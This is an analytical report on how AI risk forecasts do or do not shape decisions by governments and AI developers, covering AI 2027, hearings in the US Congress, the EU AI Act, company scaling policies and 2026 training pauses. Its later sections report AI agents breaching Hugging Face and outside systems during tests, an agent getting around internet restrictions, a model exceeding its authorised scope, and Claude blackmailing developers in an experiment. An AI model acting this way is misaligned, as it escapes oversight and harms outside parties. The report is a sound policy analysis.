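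Uptake was still modest. Czech Priorities found that only about a quarter of promising contacts completed the process, and that a handful of partners had acted on the reports. The Slovak finance ministry, for example, requested probabilities of unusual economic outcomes to help check its own judgement. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. So asking officials what they want to know, and then forecasting it, is not enough to ensure that they use the forecasts.

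A forecast made soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had a clearer effect. Widely circulated estimates put the number of refugees who would reach the Czech Republic by the end of 2022 in the tens of thousands. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* says the think tank used its forecasters' estimates to create scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. The actual number was over 430,000. Czech Priorities and another research group used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees, and several ministries drew on it to plan help with housing, schooling and work. By then the ministries had to prepare for refugees anyway, and the study combined the forecast with advice on what to do.

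The involvement of well-known experts in the project probably did little to increase the trust of the officials who worked directly with Czech Priorities. But the experts' names were important when those officials passed the reports to colleagues who didn't know about forecasting. The officials had met the forecasting team and helped write the questions, while their colleagues had little but the names to go on. The analysts in Doberstein's Canadian experiment were in a similar position when they judged research partly by the name attached to it.

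### Irrelevance or distrust

People who say forecasts are irrelevant have often seen officials ignore them, and their experience deserves weight. But they mostly tell stories from their own careers, without recording how many forecasts officials received or what happened to each. Many also sell forecasting services or depend on grants to provide them.

Officials may also find it easier to call a report irrelevant than to say they don't believe it. The Swift Centre's director asked dozens of policy officials about large forecasting reports, and most laughed and said they had no time for them. They may have been too busy, but officials find time for sources they trust, so part of the reason may be that they didn't expect the reports to be any good.

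Practical objections can also conceal judgements about status. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that government reports can't easily cite forecasts from open platforms, because they don't come from the kinds of experts policymakers usually rely on. This difficulty reflects a preference for experts who are presumed credible over forecasters whose accuracy has been scored, as well as a problem of format.

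Some experts reject good advice even when it answers their exact question. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes an experiment in which forecasters received high-quality advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely than non-experts to ignore it, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Relevance can't explain the difference, because both groups were given the advice to help them answer forecasting questions.

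An interviewer could tell which of the two explanations applies by asking an official whether she would use the same forecast if it came from her own department's economists. If she would, she objects to the source. Otherwise, a more famous forecaster or a longer track record is unlikely to help.

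## Case reports: governments and AI forecasts

Few officials have said publicly which AI forecasts they have read. The most senior to do so is US Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned one, almost certainly *AI 2027*, in a May 2025 interview.

### The vice president and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was about six weeks old at the time, too new for any of its predictions to be scored, so readers had to judge it by its authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that many people in the field thought had held up well. He had also worked at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. His co-author Scott Alexander, who writes a widely read blog, helped turn *AI 2027* into a story.

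Kokotajlo risked a fortune to give his warning. This shows that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make the dates he forecast more accurate.

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat brought Kokotajlo to a much larger audience on 15 May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance was the next guest on the podcast. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat mentioned Kokotajlo's prophecies of doom and asked how much Vance worried about AI. Vance hadn't listened to the podcast, but near the end of his answer he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

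So Vance had noticed the forecast, but it is harder to tell whether he believed it. He said he was worried, but his examples were teenagers growing attached to chatbots, the end of secure bank accounts, and attacks on communications in space. He was optimistic about jobs, and pointed out that there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine arrived. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI systems take over AI research within a few years and may then escape human control. Vance had already played down safety worries in a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but he gave no probability then or in the interview, so we can't calculate how much the forecast changed his views, if at all.

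Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

*AI 2027* may even have strengthened that fear. Its plot depends on a race between an American company and a Chinese one. The Americans slow down in one ending but not in the other. The story presents the second ending as a disaster, but a reader who already thinks of AI as a contest with China can still conclude that the US has to win. Vance was in effect asking for a forecast of what China would do if America paused, and a story with two endings doesn't give him a probability.

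Two months after Vance's interview, the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which was in line with what it had said before the interview. No US measure found so far can be attributed to the scenario.

### Kokotajlo and Congress

Congress began to discuss superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything) soon after *AI 2027* came out. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to be "aligned with human values". A journalist who follows AI policy wrote in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* that the members' awareness of the subject would have been unthinkable just months earlier.

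The lawmakers and witnesses pointed to things other than the scenario. According to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and described a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. One witness, Mark Beall, cited Nobel and Turing laureates and a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may arrive early. Transformer reports that another member mentioned an experiment in which the AI model Claude blackmailed its developers.

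Witnesses who did give Congress dates could get them from AI companies. *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who all expected very capable AI within about five years. These men have a financial interest in such forecasts, but a lawmaker would recognise their job titles and probably not a superforecaster's name.

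Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had lost confidence in the company. His five-minute talk didn't mention *AI 2027*, whose predictions for 2025 had mostly come true more slowly than it described. In the talk, he referred to his forecasting record only once, saying he had predicted that AI systems' reasoning would become harder to monitor.

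Kokotajlo also pointed to an incident in July, when about a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told the senators that automated research would involve swarms of agents hundreds of times larger.

The subcommittee was already investigating that breach. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had written to OpenAI three weeks earlier, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks". Hawley cited the warnings without a number or a forecaster's record, in a letter about something that had already happened. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response. A senator investigating a breach can demand documents about it and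 set a deadline, which he can't do with a forecast such as a 50% chance of automated research in 2028.

Kokotajlo asked for more transparency from AI companies and for them to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to perhaps 10%. He said this would slow the race significantly, but he did not say by how many months. A senator would need an estimate like that to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks.

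### Epoch AI and the European compute threshold

Epoch AI supplies governments with estimates of how much computing power, or "compute", developers use to train their models. Many companies no longer disclose this figure.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so falls under stricter rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators settled the rule in December 2023. Epoch's estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Anyone who wanted a threshold that would cover GPT-4 and few other models needed an estimate like this.

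That makes it plausible that Epoch informed the threshold, but no public document found so far shows that it did. Citations in official papers can't settle the question. The European Commission issued its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, 19 months after the negotiators agreed on the number, so a reference to Epoch there proves only later use. British government papers also use Epoch's estimates, but Britain had no part in setting the EU's threshold. Six weeks before the negotiators' deal, a US executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and the EU may have adopted the same approach with a lower number.

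Epoch's limited success with officials probably comes partly from offering estimates they can use without accepting any view of the future. An estimate of GPT-4's training compute, for example, describes a model that already exists, and officials can apply it directly to a rule written in the same units.

They do need a forecast to know how long the rule will work. If compute for the leading models grows fourfold a year, a threshold set just below the largest model's compute will be about a sixteenth of the largest model's compute after two years, and will cover many models that nobody had in mind. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes. If the Commission cited an Epoch projection in a dated paper to explain such an amendment, that would be much better evidence of influence than anything available now.

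### Hinton's closed briefing

Few forecasters are presumed more credible than Geoffrey Hinton. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. On 16 September 2026, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, he briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. According to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), this was a briefing and not a hearing, so nobody kept a public record or testified under oath. The only public accounts of it come from what participants told reporters afterwards.

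When asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) presents this as a deadline for passing safeguards. The headline of *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, presents it as a prediction that people will probably lose control of AI within a year without safeguards. These are different forecasts, and Hinton's own remark can't be scored for accuracy because he didn't say what would visibly happen in a year if Congress did nothing.

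Some of the lawmakers seem to have believed him or already agreed with him. SBS, citing NBC News, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of having the last few minutes to get meaningful control of AI agents. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity as a superior species would be reason to take the risk seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

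Kennedy had in effect named an action threshold of 1%. Suppose a senator with that threshold had thought the danger was zero, then heard the 10% forecast circulating in Washington that month. He would reach his threshold by giving the forecast a weight of only 0.1. The students in the stock experiment gave more weight than that to a taxi driver with a bad record. Someone like Kennedy would therefore hardly have needed to know about Hinton's Nobel Prize to be persuaded that the risk deserved attention.

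The forecast may have helped draw people to the briefing, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came, although Sanders had invited both parties. The senators who most needed persuading presumably stayed away. Sanders himself didn't need persuading. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported on 4 September that he and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence, five days before Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed his plan for the briefing.

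The Hugging Face breach also gave the other speakers credibility. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) lists Ajeya Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark as speakers alongside Hinton. In 2020, Cotra wrote one of the best-known forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, but Stan introduces her as an investigator of the breach.

After the briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control, using a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it. According to HuffPost Greece, he was concerned about the bill's effect on innovation, so a more credible estimate of the danger might not have changed his mind. The House was leaving for its election recess at the time.

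### Warnings and responses in Washington

The dates help to separate the effects of forecasts, incidents and politics.

| 2026 | Warning or incident | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Two House members file a "kill switch" bill |
| Early September | Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns with a public warning | Hawley opens his inquiry; a bipartisan Senate bill gains support |
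| Mid-September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown; Hinton briefs Congress | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction; Senate talks continue |
| 28–30 September | A 22-author paper appears; Kokotajlo testifies | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |

The kill-switch bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down powerful models and would let the government order a shutdown. SBS describes it as a response to the Hugging Face breach. The bill preceded Hinton's briefing by about two months, so the briefing can't have prompted it.

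The breach and Coxon's resignation are both plausible triggers for the Senate talks, and both may have contributed. SBS credits the breach with reviving the talks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, so the lack of a Senate response in August doesn't show that the breach had no effect on senators.

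Coxon had little or no forecasting record and was reporting other people's beliefs. His standing came from having worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and from giving up his job. But Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". A listener who suspects this has no reason to treat the resignation as a costly signal, since the supposed organisers could have compensated him.

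Gold's sources thought the bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress still disagreed, and named OpenAI as the most supportive of the talks. Companies have their own reasons to want a federal law. In June, AI companies were lobbying Congress to deal with a patchwork of state and local rules, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. A senator who backs a bill that the industry also supports may therefore not be acting on a forecast.

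Trump did not change his position. When a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing to China. Sanger and Volz, who quote this reply in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, found almost no substantive response in Washington to a month of warnings that included a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists. Oliphant (2026) was still describing the same position on 22 September in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*.

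Yet the administration had already acted on AI risk that year, after seeing what a model could do. In May, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that it was being "dragged, kicking and screaming" into supervising the release of the most powerful models, as officials came to understand the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. In June, Trump signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release, according to Semafor. Forecasters had warned about AI hacking for years. Their warnings may have helped officials understand Mythos's abilities more quickly, but there is no sign that officials would have acted without Mythos.

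On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

The 22-author paper had appeared one day earlier. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it included some tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Six companies and the White House could hardly have agreed on an accord overnight, so the paper almost certainly didn't cause it. Hinton's briefing came early enough to influence the accord, but he had asked for a slowdown, which the accord doesn't contain. The breach is a better explanation, because auditors and internal controls are at least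 aimed at that kind of failure. A voluntary agreement may also have suited the president, who opposed binding rules, and the companies, which preferred to avoid them.

The *International AI Safety Report* had a better route into government than any of these warnings. Governments commissioned it after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and many of them nominate members of its advisory panel, so they were very unlikely to overlook it. But the report makes no recommendations, so a government can welcome all of it without deciding anything. Its latest main edition came out in February, and no American measure from that September has a visible connection to it. The report may still inform officials before something goes wrong, but that effect would leave very little trace.

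### Congress after the midterm elections

The elections of November 2026 changed the odds of legislation more than any forecast had. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Wiblin, who argues for stronger AI rules, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans.

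Representative Lori Trahan, a member of the new majority, has proposed that independent experts test leading models against safety standards, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account that relays Reuters reporting. Negotiators on the bipartisan Senate bill want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, is also asking for standards.

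Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto a bill that passed. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need votes from four Republican senators to pass Congress, but an override would need votes from 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

So a forecaster who wants a binding law has to persuade the eleventh most sympathetic Republican senator, whose opinion of her matters more than the average senator's. That senator probably wasn't at Hinton's briefing, and may care less about a Nobel Prize or a Brier score than about what voters at home think. Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

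He expects the easiest progress on measures that already have support in both parties, such as protecting models from Chinese theft and tightening export controls on chips. AI forecasts would have little influence on such votes, since many legislators already wanted to be tough on China.

### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel, whose members the European Commission selects for their expertise and their independence from AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

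To issue an alert, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert has to describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

It doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything. But after informing the board of national representatives, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter:

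- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also respond to an alert by classifying a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk, which makes the stricter rules apply to it.

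"Reason to suspect" is a sensibly low standard. Demanding documents takes the Commission little effort, and it can drop the matter if they are reassuring. Under the cost-loss rule, a small probability of serious harm is therefore enough to justify the demand, though a recall would need a much higher probability.

However, the word "concrete" excludes many AI forecasts. A panel that put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2035 at 10% couldn't send that forecast as an alert, because it doesn't concern a particular model. The panel could send an alert that a named model has a 10% chance of enabling a serious cyberattack within a year, and include test results and the reasoning behind the number.

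No public record of a qualified alert has been found. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, so the panel may have sent some privately. The Commission also didn't gain its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August 2026.

Unlike the FDA's advisory committees, the panel can raise a concern without waiting for the regulator to ask. Its members don't need a senator's invitation or a famous name to do so. Their reputations still matter when the Commission decides how seriously to take the alert, and Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to explain that decision to the public.

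### Forecasts that developers owe the Commission

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to make their own forecasts. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Under the code, signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm from a model, in numbers or in words.

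The code also lets companies use outside forecasts. They may consider aggregate forecasts and surveys when they estimate these dates, and forecasts of general trends, such as growth in compute, when they assess risk. These terms don't require them to consult any independent forecast.

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office in 2026 that it expects to reach its next cyber tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, then reaches it in February 2027. The Office can now compare the outcome with a forecast from the organisation that knows most about the model. After several such forecasts, it could tell which companies tend to predict dangerous capabilities too late, and start its own preparations earlier. But the developer defines the tiers and largely decides when its model has crossed one, as OpenAI did with the danger levels that people tried to predict in 2025. The developer may also prefer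 to forecast a late date, because an early one invites questions about whether its safeguards will be ready.

The code requires companies to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where needed to deal with systemic risk, so outsiders will have trouble scoring the estimates. The AI Office could ask an independent panel to estimate the same dates before it reads the company's estimates, and keep a record of both.

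## Case reports: AI developers and outside forecasts

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would speed up the race between AI developers and weaken their safety standards. To help decide how to release the model, the company recruited forecasters to predict how timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

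OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, summarises the forecasters' answers. They expected that delaying the release by "a further six months" would reduce acceleration, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI judged the forecasters' expertise by their "quantitative track record" in forecasting competitions, according to a footnote.

OpenAI asked the forecasters conditional questions about choices that it controlled and was about to make. The forecasters' past predictions had been scored for accuracy. This design is close to what people who promote forecasting recommend.

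OpenAI didn't publish the number of forecasters, their probabilities or how much they expected a delay to help, so nobody can score the forecasts or calculate how much weight OpenAI gave them. It also didn't say whether the forecasts changed its plans. It spent six months on safety work before the launch and gave acceleration risk as one reason. The forecasters were considering a further six months, which OpenAI didn't indicate that it had added. But it didn't say when it consulted the forecasters, so some of the first six months may have followed their advice.

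OpenAI did respond to the forecast about publicity, saying it had learned from recent releases that keeping quiet may achieve little when a new capability is easy for anyone to use. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had launched four months earlier as a "research preview". The objection was reasonable, and it shows that OpenAI weighed the forecast against its own recent experience. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental".

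A delay would also have cost OpenAI six months of sales, while any benefit from a slower race would have gone to everyone. This is why a developer's action threshold is usually higher than a regulator's.

The system card contains much more detail about an outside test. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. OpenAI listed some of the tasks and acknowledged that the testers had neither the final model nor the ability to fine-tune it. However, the result gave OpenAI no reason to delay, so we can't tell whether it would have taken a worrying test result more seriously than it took the forecast.

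### Who can overrule whom

Developers now have written rules for deciding when to act on forecasts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a forecast can be enough to meet a threshold. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the speed of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic makes this forecast itself and doesn't have to seek outside estimates.

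Another commitment depends on a forecast about competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses this threshold, or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Epoch AI or another outside group could help estimate how far behind competitors are, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to consult one.

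Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the assessment.

Outside review is compulsory only when the trust requests it, or when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out information that readers need to judge the danger. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, a reason to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic. They don't need a record of accurate forecasts. They can publish their disagreements, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway.

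OpenAI gives outsiders even less of a formal role. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group "may opt" to seek independent opinions. In-house forecasts matter more, because if they suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will assess the model before it is ready for release.

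| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of in-house forecasts | Expected acceleration can trigger a threshold | Forecast danger can bring an assessment forward |
| Outside opinion | Compulsory in two situations | Optional |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with approval from the board and trust | Leadership, with oversight from a board committee |
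| Duty to follow outside advice | None | None |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, adds external research, market analysis and outside experts to the possible sources for a risk assessment. An outside forecast could enter through any of these. (The EU code's forecasting duties, described in the previous section, apply as well.)

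Google DeepMind's framework seems to give forecasting the smallest explicit role. *Powerful Predictions*, which looked at earlier versions of all three companies' frameworks, found no explicit forecasting in Google DeepMind's and only a passing mention in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind has used "early warning" tests, which are meant to flag a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. Setting the alarm level for such a test requires an implicit forecast of how much models will improve before the next test.

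An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's changelog that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It thought this posed little risk in 2024 but that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

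In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A panel of forecasters with good records might be particularly useful when tests can no longer determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead published its own report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

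GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomes the company's new risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to continue when competitors do, so even the most credible outside forecast doesn't oblige it to stop if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that earlier versions had made it easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause on its own under some conditions.

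### The study of biological risk

A forecast is more useful to a developer if it estimates what safeguards would achieve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did this for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again under various assumptions about language models and safeguards. These are the median expert's answers:

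| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the risk by about 0.85 percentage points. Because the scenario involves at least 100,000 deaths, the safeguards would save at least 850 lives in the year on average. A government that values a life at $10 million should be willing to pay $8.5 billion for the whole package. A company that expected to bear 1% of the loss would pay only $85 million.

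The 0.4% estimate applies only if AI companies make it hard for users to get around their models' restrictions and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A company can't put both measures in place by itself, so a developer deciding whether to improve its own safeguards would need a separate estimate for that measure.

Most of the forecasters were badly wrong about timing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, they didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, three months before the study came out.

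The participants' error about timing doesn't show that their 1.5% estimate of risk is wrong, because predicting when AI will pass a test is different from predicting what people will do with it. But a developer has reason to be cautious about adopting the estimate. Participants who thought AI was many years from passing the test may have taken an early success as a sign that AI was improving quickly at everything, including practical laboratory help. If o3 was good at the test but much less useful in a laboratory, 1.5% would be too high.

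In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, an outbreak would be about twice as likely.

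In the public statements found so far, no developer cites the study as a reason for adding safeguards. Anthropic had activated its stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the study appeared. The companies that Bengio and colleagues describe as adding safeguards that year did so because their own tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

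The "can't rule out" standard requires little evidence for action. A company that applies it will add safeguards when it thinks a model is probably harmless but isn't sure, so it may not need an outside panel to persuade it. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold on this basis, without direct evidence that they had. Still, some developers may have used the study privately, as the institute's chief executive says they have done with its work in general.

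### How developers use METR's work

OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which a company decides in advance what protections it will need when its models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI could adopt this rule without accepting any particular forecast of when those capabilities would arrive.

Developers also extend METR's trend lines. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling roughly every four months. If this continued, it wrote, AI could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. METR put the 50% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Starting from 16 hours, three doublings would bring it to 128 hours a year later, or about three working weeks.

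But Anthropic used the trend in a public argument about where AI was heading, which is different from using it to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic also has internal data that METR lacks, and may have expected rapid progress without METR's chart. If so, the chart is a convenient way for the company to explain its view to outsiders, who have more reason to trust METR's measurements than Anthropic's. METR has warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so developers who extend the trend now start from an uncertain point.

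### The pauses of 2026

The pauses in 2026 are the clearest recent cases of developers slowing down for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the following week OpenAI announced that its models were involved and said it expected such incidents to become more common.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two main reasons for its response: the breach, and preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research, but it didn't mention an outside forecast.

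The dates help to show which evidence led to which step.

| 2026 | New evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | OpenAI immediately suspends research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra may be at the Critical level | It requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| By 18 August | Both of the above | It pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold |
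| August | Anthropic has found that its models breached outside systems during tests | It pauses some of its riskier training for several weeks |
| September | An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on models OpenAI intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun pausing other work earlier in August because of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. A month later, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

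OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face may have led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. According to Axios, Anthropic said it had discovered breaches by its models after that disclosure. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic described its pause and said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but it says it did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was never monitored. OpenAI already had general warnings about AI hacking. A forecast of which kind of run was likely to go wrong might have been more useful, but outsiders would have struggled to make one without knowing how OpenAI organised its research.

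After the breach, OpenAI extended monitoring. It estimates that the new system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said in a briefing that safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Appeals from inside the companies

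In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei explicitly bases his argument on where AI is heading. He points out that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks political institutions move far too slowly to keep up.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make the same commitment.

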